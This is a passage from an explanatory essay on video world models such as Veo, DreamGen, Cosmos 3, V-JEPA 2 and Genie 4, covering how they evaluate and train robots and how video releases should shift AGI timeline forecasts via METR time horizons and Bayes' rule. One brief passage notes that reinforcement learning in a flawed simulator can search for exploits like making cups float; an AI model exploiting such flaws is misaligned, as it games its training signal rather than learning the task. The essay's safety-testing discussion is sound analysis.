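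In ordinary conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones, though they were too low. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulation, and contact with small objects often went wrong. These faults probably make good attempts fail more often than they make bad ones succeed, which would lower every version's score but have little effect on the ranking.

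To measure ranking errors, Choromanski and colleagues used a score that counts a mistake more heavily when the true gap is large:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 70, 50 and 40 percent of the time in reality, and the simulator swaps the last two. Each of those two contributes 0.10 and the first contributes nothing, so the score is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. A perfect ranking scores 0.

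The researchers also changed the scenes, adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the simulator ranked these changes by difficulty with an MMRV of 0.06, and predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. That correlation is not statistically significant, because with only four conditions it would have to exceed 0.95. The simulator had trouble telling policies apart on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly on them.

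The simulator was also useful for finding dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both with real props. The simulator doesn't need to predict success rates accurately for this purpose, because engineers can check each suspected fault on a real robot under safe conditions.

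In their survey *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) write that video models can replace costly trials without making evaluation less reliable. The Veo study supports this for choosing between policies on short tasks. A manufacturer would still have to test real robots to learn whether a robot drops one glass in a hundred.

### Training robots on generated video

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence, in *DreamGen*, that generated video can teach real robots. They trained an open video generator, usually Wan 2.1, on recordings of a robot that people controlled remotely. They then gave it a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A second network, trained on real recordings, inferred the motor commands between frames. Finally, they trained a policy to predict these commands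 from the generated frames.

In the hardest test, the only recordings of the humanoid robot were 2,884 examples of it picking things up and putting them down. The researchers generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as opening a laptop or using a vacuum cleaner, and trained the policy for these behaviours only on the generated videos. The table gives average success rates on real robots.

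| Test | Real recordings only | With generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Four practised tasks, GR1 humanoid | 37% | 46.4% |
| Three practised tasks, Franka arm | 23% | 37% |
| Two practised tasks, SO-100 arm | 21% | 45.5% |
| 14 new behaviours in a familiar place, GR1 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| 13 tasks in new places, GR1 | 0% | 28.5% |

The baseline for new behaviours is above zero partly because some tasks gave partial credit. In the water-pouring task, for example, picking up the bottle earned half a point. The robot still gained skills that nobody had demonstrated on it. The generator's training data presumably included internet videos of people pouring water and opening laptops, and it could generate video of the robot doing the same.

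Imitating videos is also safer than reinforcement learning in a flawed simulator. If a cup floats in one generated clip, the policy learns from one bad example, but it doesn't search for ways to make cups float.

The video generator needed training on robot data before it could help. According to an AI judge, the original Wan 2.1 followed none of the instructions for the humanoid. After training on the humanoid's recordings, it followed between 48 and 72 percent, depending on the kind of test. The researchers also had to photograph every new place. The comparison shows that generated examples of a new behaviour are better than no examples, which is an easier test than matching 50 real demonstrations.

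Jang and colleagues compared eight generators and found that those with higher combined scores for following instructions and obeying physics produced better policies in a simulated kitchen. More accurate video may therefore make better robots, but the combined score does not show which of the two mattered more. Each time the number of generated videos was multiplied by the same factor, policies in that kitchen improved by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took more additional videos than the last. Generating 240,000 examples took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per example.

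### Predicting video and actions together

DreamGen uses separate networks to generate video and to choose actions, whereas Cosmos 3 can do both in one. It represents an action as a change in position and orientation between two moments:

$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\, T_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the position and orientation of a camera, hand or gripper at time $t$. This format can describe the movements of cars, people and robots, so Cosmos 3 can learn from all of them. It can predict video from actions, infer actions from video, or generate both together, after which a robot can carry out the generated actions.

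NVIDIA further trained a version of Cosmos 3 on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings. When NVIDIA wrote its report, this version ranked first on RoboArena, a comparison of robot policies. In NVIDIA's summary of results, it scored 39.7 for robot control, compared with 28.1 for π0.5, a leading policy that does not generate video. Learning to predict video may explain the advantage, but Cosmos 3 also learned from language, images and a large amount of action data.

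Pai, Achenbach and colleagues built mimic-video by adding robot control to a pretrained video model. They report that it needs about a tenth as much robot data as a policy based on a model of images and text. They argue that a video model already represents how things move, so it only has to learn control from the robot recordings.

Genie 4's robotics demonstration, in which Gemini 4 Argon supplies the plan as captions, is at a much earlier stage. Hadsell and colleagues say this opens an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", but they give no success rates and don't report training a robot in it. If a caption describes the gripper lifting a test tube, Genie 4 is supposed to show the tube rising. That could be useful for making instructional videos like DreamGen's. For a robot to practise, the outcome has to depend on its own movements, so that the tube falls when its grip is poor.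 The Veo simulator takes arm positions as input for this reason.

### Planning without drawing the future

Meta's V-JEPA 2 controls a robot without generating any frames. An encoder $E$ turns the current picture $o_t$ and a picture of the goal $o_g$ into lists of numbers. A predictor $P$ estimates how the first list will change under a series of actions, and the robot searches for the actions that bring it closest to the second:

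$$\hat a_{t:t+H} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H}} \left\lVert P\big(E(o_t),\, a_{t:t+H}\big) - E(o_g) \right\rVert$$

The robot carries out part of the plan, looks again and repeats the search. According to Zidan and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot video. By contrast, the policies in the Veo study learned from data collected by people operating a fleet of robots for a year.

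*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on Franka arms in two laboratories, without training on those tasks. The arms reached a target position every time, grasped a cup in 65 percent of attempts, and grasped a box in 25 percent. When the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate stages, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. The rates for each laboratory are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per task, so differences of 10 or 20 points mean little.

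These results support LeCun's view that a robot can use a predictor of the world that ignores most visual detail. They do not show that such a predictor is better than a video generator, because the tasks are simpler than DreamGen's and a person has to provide a picture of the goal. The two approaches are also more alike than they seem, because Dreamer 4's agent practises on compressed representations too, and Hafner and colleagues turn these back into pictures mainly so that people can see what the agent imagined. Unlike V-JEPA 2, however, Dreamer 4 learned its representations by reconstructing pixels.

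If more robots plan this way, better-looking generated worlds may matter less to robotics than their developers expect. People would still want pictures to check a plan or have Gemini score it.

### Compared with physics simulators and real recordings

Developers can already train robots in physics simulators instead of generated worlds. A physics simulator calculates motion from explicit rules and keeps track of every object, so developers can check whether a task has succeeded. Skills learned in simulators have carried over to reality for years. In 2019, for instance, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a real Rubik's Cube. The developers varied quantities such as friction and size during training so that the skill would not depend on any one setting being right.

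Video generators are most promising for tasks that physics simulators handle poorly. Mei and colleagues point out that someone has to build each object in a simulator, and that simulators simplify cloth and other soft materials. Choromanski and colleagues add that making a simulated scene look like the real one can take months. A video generator, by contrast, can start from a photograph of a crumpled towel. Jang and colleagues chose tasks such as folding towels and wiping up liquid partly because they are hard to simulate.

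An engineer can find and correct a wrong rule in a physics simulator because the rule is written down. A video generator's mistakes are harder to correct because they arise from billions of parameters and may appear in one scene but not the next. For tasks such as walking or stacking rigid boxes, where the rules are well known, a generated world adds little beyond more varied scenery.

Systems built on video models still need real recordings. DreamGen, Cosmos 3, mimic-video, V-JEPA 2 and the Veo simulator all learned from recordings of real robots, and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of the game it had to play. The amount needed may keep falling. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only 100 of those hours, it kept 85 percent of the benefit of having all the actions, by one measure of prediction accuracy. It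 also responded fairly well to controls in parts of the game where its training data included video but no actions. If the same holds for robots, they could learn most of what they need from ordinary video, and a short period of recorded movement could connect that knowledge to a particular body.

A fair test of Google DeepMind's argument would train three copies of one robot policy on equal budgets, one in Genie, one in a physics simulator, and one on real demonstrations. All three would then attempt the same household tasks in real rooms that none had seen. If the copy trained in Genie did best, or did things the others could not, that would be the first strong evidence that general generated worlds produce skills that are useful outside them.

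## Where a video release enters a timeline forecast

A better video model would change almost none of the inputs to the best-known timeline forecasts of 2026, because those forecasts are based mostly on how well AI writes software and does AI research. It could matter more to a forecast of AI that can also do physical work. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what a Genie demonstration shows but disagree about whether it brings AGI closer, if only one of them counts physical work as part of AGI.

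### How much of AGI is visual or physical

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive skills. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and divides 100 points equally among ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and speed. It scores GPT-4 at 27 points and GPT-5 at 57.

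Visual processing counts for 10 of the 100 points: 4 for perception, 3 for generating images and video, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for scanning a picture quickly. The 3 generation points are split equally among simple images, complicated images and short natural videos. The sample video prompts are easy, such as a person typing or a grizzly bear catching a fish. Current video generators can presumably earn the video point already, so a better one would not raise the score.

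Recognising what is wrong with a video is worth more points than making one. A system earns 2 of the 4 perception points for proficiency at any one of five tasks, and the other 2 only if it is proficient at all five. One task is judging whether a clip is physically plausible, and proficiency requires a score above 85 percent on IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics. A system that is proficient at the other four tasks but fails this one misses 2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues connect this task with Meta's attempts to build world models.

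*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers different illustrative weights, with 8 percent for visual processing and 14 percent for reasoning. An ability with a small weight can still be essential. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and one with 90 points but no vision could not read a chart or find a button on a screen.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators and sensors. They use a separate term, replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter is closer to replacement AI. It covers highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify whether that work includes plumbing and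 nursing. A forecaster who thinks it does has to predict progress in robotics as well as in software.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a widely cited AGI question that explicitly requires a robot. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists four conditions for a single system:

- It can hold a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, without judges exposing it as a machine.
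- It averages at least 90 percent on a broad exam, with at least 75 percent in every subject.
- It solves at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.
- Given suitable hardware and readable instructions, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4.

The exam and the programming problems are several years old, and leading models have very likely reached the required level. The model car is probably one of the main obstacles left, so progress on simulated worlds could matter more to this forecast than to the others. In March 2026, the estimate from about 1,800 forecasters was September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki.

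### What the forecasts are made of

Most detailed forecasts of 2026 start from the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's basic method assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

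$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of three-hour tasks.

These figures have become uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder as their length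 increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations chosen to help show whether AI can speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks let forecasts take account of judgement, but not of physical skill.

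The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that converts such measurements into dates. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute, a combination of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, an Automated Coder would require. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It attributes the change to a new version of METR's measure, results for new language models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and a lower estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

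Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, so the group added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced two, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI. Uplift is their preferred method. If $u_0$ is the uplift today and the amount above 1 doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

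$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, that the doubling time $d$ is six months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a fivefold speed-up. The part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. A new video model changes this result only if it makes engineers faster or changes how quickly their speed is growing.

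The group's November forecast concerned a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

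An older forecast depends on software in the same way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated time horizons to month-long tasks, then estimated the further delays before AI could do all research engineering and, later, all AI research. Its dates now look wrong, but every step in the calculation concerned work at a computer.

| Measure or forecast | Main inputs | What a better video model could change |
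|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Human working times and AI success rates, mostly on software tasks | Almost nothing |
| Automated Coder | Time horizons, coding uplift, revenue, effective compute | Revenue, if a video product sells well |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Estimated speed-up of AI research and the share due to AI | Nothing directly |
| Score from Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | At most 1 point for generating video, and possibly 2 for judging it |
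| Metaculus AGI question | Forecasters' judgement of when one system will meet four conditions | The chance of assembling the model car |

Revenue is a weak exception, because forecasters would learn little about coding from income earned by selling clips. A large video project could even delay the Automated Coder slightly, since chips used to train a video model are unavailable for training a language model. A video release could bring these forecasts forward only if it affected something that their inputs miss or will register only later. It could do so by supplying training data, improving vision, helping robots practise or showing that scaling works beyond text.

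### Video as a new supply of training data

If developers run out of good text, video is the obvious next source of training data. People have filmed far more of the world than they have described in writing, and a model that learned from those recordings might acquire knowledge that text lacks.

The words spoken in videos would not help much. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of continuous speech contain 9 billion words, whereas large language models train on trillions. The benefit would have to come from the pictures. Learning from video helped Dreamer 4 and mimic-video learn to act, but those results don't show that it makes a model better at programming or mathematics, the skills that would bring an Automated Coder closer.

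A shortage of text may also matter less than it once seemed. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well there because programs can check the answers. A model can make as many attempts at a programming problem as its developer can afford, so progress in these areas depends less on finding new text. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, but it isn't obvious that footage of streets and kitchens would help there either.

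A new video generator provides little evidence that training on video improves other abilities, because it shows only that video data can make better video. A more informative experiment would train two models on the same text, add video to one of them, and compare the two on problems that involve no pictures. Researchers should run the experiment twice, first giving the video-trained model additional computing power and then giving both models the same total. If video helped only in the first version, more training on text might have helped as much.

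### Vision as a missing skill

Leading language models make a disproportionate share of their simple mistakes on questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to show whether a model gets them right consistently.

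The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that the models often misread the picture, and that longer reasoning doesn't correct the misreading.

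The 73 percent figure is a share of errors on a test that leaves out memory over weeks, research judgement and physical skill, so it doesn't mean that vision makes up three quarters of what AI still lacks. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and the share depends on how many of those questions had pictures. The best models made few errors in total.

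*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between people and models. The researchers tested 25 models on 522 questions about what a picture or clip implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running after a bus. They chose tasks by whether people agreed on the answer. People answered 93.1 percent correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent with the pictures and only 6.6 percent without them. The researchers attributed 53 percent of the models' failures to perception, even though they had rejected questions that tested only sharp eyesight. They attributed another 41 percent to inferring things the picture doesn't show, such as an earlier event or a hidden object, and only 5 percent to faulty logic.

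*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 questions on tasks from reading text to tracking objects. But models do better than people on some visual judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 percent of questions about spatial relations in real scenes, compared with 87.2 percent for people. On questions about whether something counts as near, the figures were 85.6 and 71.3 percent. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. In simulated scenes, people did better than all the untuned models.

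Training on video generation would plausibly help. A generator has to place everything in a scene and produce what happens next, and much of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is about what happened before the picture or will happen after it. The probing experiments showed that the activations of some video generators distinguish possible from impossible events, which language models often misjudge when given a clip. Sora 2 also did better than three leading language models on puzzles that require judging geometry by eye.

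But video generators themselves often lose or add objects, and their training gives little weight to details as small as a wisp of steam. A generator can also draw a plausible group of mugs without counting them, whereas the question has one correct answer. Training a model directly on questions about pictures targets the missing skill more closely, and learning to predict video in an abstract form, as V-JEPA does, may do so too.

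Language models are improving at these tasks. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, scores rose from 31.2 percent for GPT-6 Sol to 46.6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 30.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 44.6 percent for Opus 5.5. Guo and colleagues don't identify which training changes were responsible, so video could have contributed. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model that handles text and images, teaching only one to generate video, and giving both the visual questions from Kelly and colleagues. If the copy that generates video made far fewer mistakes, learning to generate video would be a way to improve perception. An impressive clip from a separate video model doesn't show this, because the language model that misreads the neon sign has learned nothing from it.

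Better vision could also affect forecasts of computer work. Hendrycks and colleagues note that weak visual reasoning limits agents in complex digital environments, where they may have to use programs designed for people to look at. An AI doing AI research can usually read code and numbers directly, so it needs vision less than an AI doing an architect's job.

### Practice for robots

Simulated practice matters most to forecasts whose definition of general intelligence includes physical work, because it could replace some of the scarce recordings of real robots. DreamGen's humanoid is the best evidence that generated video can teach a robot new behaviours, but nobody has yet shown that a robot can learn them by practising in a general world model such as Genie.

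The Ferrari model shows how far these demonstrations are from the Metaculus condition. Building it means fitting many small parts together in the right order, probably over several hours. The Veo simulator was unreliable at contact with small objects, so a robot that practised inserting a screw in it might learn to push the screw through solid plastic. Genie 4's sessions are also far too short for the whole build.

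The condition is otherwise lenient. One successful demonstration is enough, and forecasters can assume suitable hardware, so the robot doesn't have to be reliable or affordable. The requirement for a unified system is stricter. Manifold's copy of the rules excludes specialised subsystems cobbled together, and the system must be able to name the parts as it assembles the car. A model such as Cosmos 3, which handles language, video and robot actions together, fits this requirement more naturally than a language model that relies on a separate robot controller.

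A video release would affect the Metaculus forecast most if it came with evidence of fine manipulation on a real robot. For replacement AI, success rates and costs matter too, because a robot that builds a car in only one of twenty attempts would not replace factory workers.

### Evidence that scaling works beyond text

A video release might also be evidence about AI in general, even if nobody ever uses the model for research or robotics. Language models are built by training a large network to predict vast amounts of data. If the same approach also produces broad abilities in video, it is more likely to work for the skills AI still lacks, and a forecaster could be more confident that progress won't stall when text-based methods reach their limits.

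Some results support this. Veo 3 solved far more mazes than Veo 2, with no reported training on mazes. Many researchers had tried to improve spatial judgement by adding 3D inputs or geometric modules, but in *FlowBench*, GPT-6 Astra did better than people on real scenes without explicit 3D inputs. The paper's evaluation could not determine whether scale, data or something else was responsible.

Evidence from physics tests is less favourable, since a targeted change in training helped Cosmos 3 about as much as quadrupling its size. Using more computation to answer each question also has limits. Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning and image tools brought only modest gains on intuitive visual questions.

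For a forecast of automated coding, the rate at which AI is improving at coding is much better evidence of whether scaling works than video is. Once a forecaster knows that the length of coding tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four months, a sharper video adds little. Video is more informative about abilities that have no such record. For example, if AGI requires robots and the forecaster doubts that large-scale training will work for them, a jump in video models' ability to predict the effects of unfamiliar actions would be a good reason to reconsider.

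### If AI automates research first

Many forecasters expect AI to take over software engineering and AI research before robots become generally capable. On this view, progress in video would be off the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines when AGI arrives. Even a forecaster who thinks AGI must be able to cook a meal could hold this view, because AI systems that do research could work on the robots.

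The argument starts from the advantages of digital work. Programs can check much of it automatically, an AI can attempt it thousands of times in parallel, and AI companies are their own first customers. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the process has begun. If AI becomes better at research than the best human teams, it can design robot controllers, write simulators, plan data collection and improve video models, and work that would have taken people ten years might take far less time.

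Let $T_p$ be the year in which people would solve general robotics with only modest help from AI. Let $T_a$ be the year in which AI automates research, and $D$ the time that automated researchers then need for robotics. General robotics arrives in the year

$$T = \min(T_p,\; T_a + D)$$

Suppose that research automation arrives in 2028 and leads to general robotics two years later, while human researchers alone would have needed until 2040. The forecast for general robotics is then 2030. On these assumptions, a breakthrough in world models that brings the human researchers' date forward to 2036 doesn't change the forecast, because automated research still gets there first.

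In the same formula, video could still matter by shortening $D$. Automated researchers can think quickly, but they still have to wait for robots to move and factories to be built. Real trials could therefore take up much of $D$, and an accurate simulator would replace some of them. If good world models cut $D$ from two years to one, general robotics would arrive in 2029. But automated researchers could presumably build better simulators than today's, so a release in 2026 gives them only a head start. The release's value also depends on whether its simulator predicts the results of real actions, which visual quality alone doesn't show.

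The weakest point in the argument is the date of research automation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and its instructions are often incomplete.

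A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real horizons also doubled every four months, a forecast that confused the two would be about 20 months too early. In the example, correcting it would move research automation from 2028 to late 2029, which would hardly change the importance of video. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If this slower growth continues, research automation could be delayed by many years, and $T_p$ could come first after all.

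METR's results on judgement support the same conclusion. A system that writes excellent code but can't design a useful evaluation may speed up human researchers without replacing them. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues relies on an estimate of how much AI is already accelerating research, which is more relevant than a coding benchmark. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and figures across that range imply quite different dates.

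The argument is strong enough that a forecaster should not assume that progress in video brings AGI closer by a similar amount. It is weaker for someone who doubts that AI research can be automated within a few years and whose definition of AGI includes physical work. For that person, robotics at human speed may determine when AGI arrives, and better world models could make that date earlier.

### Whether intelligence needs a model of the physical world

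LeCun and others object to the research-first argument because they think an AI without a grounded model of the physical world will not become generally intelligent at all, so it won't be able to automate research and then fill in the missing parts. A language model learns from text that a dropped glass breaks, while a child has also seen the glass, felt its weight and watched it slip, and can apply that experience to situations nobody has described. If abstract thought depends on this kind of experience, world models must come before AGI under any definition.

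The strongest recent support comes from visual tests. The best model correctly answers barely half of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and much longer reasoning doesn't close the gap. If a good reasoner could work out physical intuition like any other subject, more thinking should help more than it does. People constantly rely on such judgements, for instance to see that a toddler is about to reach the stairs.

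But models have advanced a long way without much grounding. GPT-4 could not process images when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it, yet it earned full marks on commonsense questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on their exam with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. Since AI contributed to this progress while video generators still make mistakes when they show water being poured, mathematics, at least, does not seem to require a reliable picture of flowing water.

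The grounding view could still be right about other kinds of work. An AI that designs laboratory experiments may need to understand how liquids, glassware and human hands behave, and it may not learn enough about this from text. Even then, it might not need to generate video, because it could learn as V-JEPA does, or from a robot's touch and movement.

The two views also predict different failures as AI takes on more research. If a lack of grounding is the main obstacle, models should fail most on tasks that involve space, objects and physical causes, and do well on equally long tasks that don't. The failures METR reported in November don't fit this pattern, since designing an AI evaluation and grading a philosophical argument require judgement but hardly any knowledge of how objects move. A better video generator probably wouldn't have helped with either.

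## How far a release should move an estimate

A better-looking video generator should raise a forecaster's probability of early AGI by only a few percentage points, because developers would probably release one whether or not AGI was close. A result that would be unlikely unless AGI was close should raise that probability much more. Forecasters can calculate the size of each change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

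### Two worked examples

Let $S$ stand for AGI arriving by a chosen date, $L$ for AGI arriving later or never, and $E$ for an observation such as a release. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid L)}$$

The left side is the odds on early AGI after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if AGI is coming by the date than if it isn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

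The inputs in these examples are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by a given date, or odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. A new video generator then appears. The forecaster judges that such a release had a probability of 0.9 if AGI will arrive by that date and 0.8 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the odds rise to 0.48 and the probability to 32.5 percent.

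Suppose instead that robots gain broad skills by practising in generated worlds, and that the forecaster thinks this is three times as likely under short timelines as under long ones. The odds rise to 1.29 and the probability to 56 percent. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so 0.3 and 0.1 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.3.

The rule also works for a whole timeline. Take a forecaster who puts 20 percent on AGI before 2030, 30 percent on 2030 to 2035, and 50 percent on later or never. To update, the forecaster multiplies each figure by the probability of the observation if AGI comes in that period, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. If the new video generator had probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in the three periods, the median date moves about five months earlier. If the robot result had probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the median moves three and a half years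 earlier, from the start of 2036 to the middle of 2032. (Both figures assume that the probability for 2030 to 2035 is spread evenly over those years.)

Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested language models that forecast events by updating in this way. When asked directly for the likelihood ratio, a model gave answers that were too large and often favoured the wrong outcome. It did better when it separately scored how typical the evidence would be under each outcome. People may not make the same mistake, but someone impressed by a demonstration can easily consider how well it fits with AGI being close and forget to consider how well it fits with AGI being decades away.

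### Releases that people already expected

In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried each time a new model comes out, even though they could have predicted that models would improve. He is writing about the probability of a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to estimates of when general intelligence will arrive. Anyone who already expects better video models next year should account for them in this year's estimate.

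Carlsmith also notes that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold. Suppose a forecaster at 30 percent believes there is a 60 percent chance that the next few releases will raise their estimate to 60 percent. Even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, the average of the future estimates would be 36 percent, so the forecaster should already be at 36 percent or higher.

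People find this difficult because seeing something is different from expecting it. In April 2023, Carlsmith read a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He found himself taking the idea that we live in a simulation more seriously, even though a friend had predicted such agents months earlier and he hadn't doubted the prediction. Walking through a Genie world could easily have the same effect. Carlsmith doesn't think people should ignore such reactions, which can reveal that they never fully believed the earlier forecast, or stick to an old number just to be consistent. But the feeling that something has become real is not by itself new information about when AGI will arrive.

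Genie 4 was fairly predictable. Google DeepMind had announced Genie 2 about ten months after the first Genie, and Genie 3 about eight months after that, so in August 2025 a simple extrapolation would have put Genie 4 in the spring or early summer of 2026. Hadsell and colleagues announced it on 27 October, nearly 15 months after Genie 3 and slightly later than expected. The use of Gemini to steer the simulation was harder to predict, and a forecaster who hadn't expected it has more reason to update on that than on the sharper pictures.

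### Evidence with a shared cause

A forecaster who counts every release separately will often count the same evidence several times. For two observations, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid S)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid L)} = \frac{P(E_1\mid S)}{P(E_1\mid L)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,S)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,L)}$$

The second ratio measures how much evidence $E_2$ adds for someone who already knows about $E_1$. Suppose two developers release similar video models a month apart, and each release alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 9, which raises a 30 percent estimate to 79 percent. But if the same new chips and published methods made both models possible, the second release was nearly certain once the first had appeared. Its ratio is then close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 56 percent, where the first release alone would put it.

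The same applies to evidence from outside video. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes models that estimate when developers will have as much computing power as some benchmark for AGI, such as the human brain. These forecasts already assume that computing power will grow and that developers will turn it into abilities, so a better video generator trained with more computing power is largely what they predicted. They would need revising if the developer got much more or much less ability from the same computing power than they assumed. Money and data raise the same problem, since the same investment boom pays for both video and language models.

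*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tries to avoid such double counting by having the language model consider a summary of the earlier evidence when it assesses each new item. The summary omits the current probability so that that number won't influence the assessment. A human forecaster can similarly write down what Genie 3, Veo 3 and recent language models had already shown, then judge how surprising Genie 4 is given that list.

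### Selected samples

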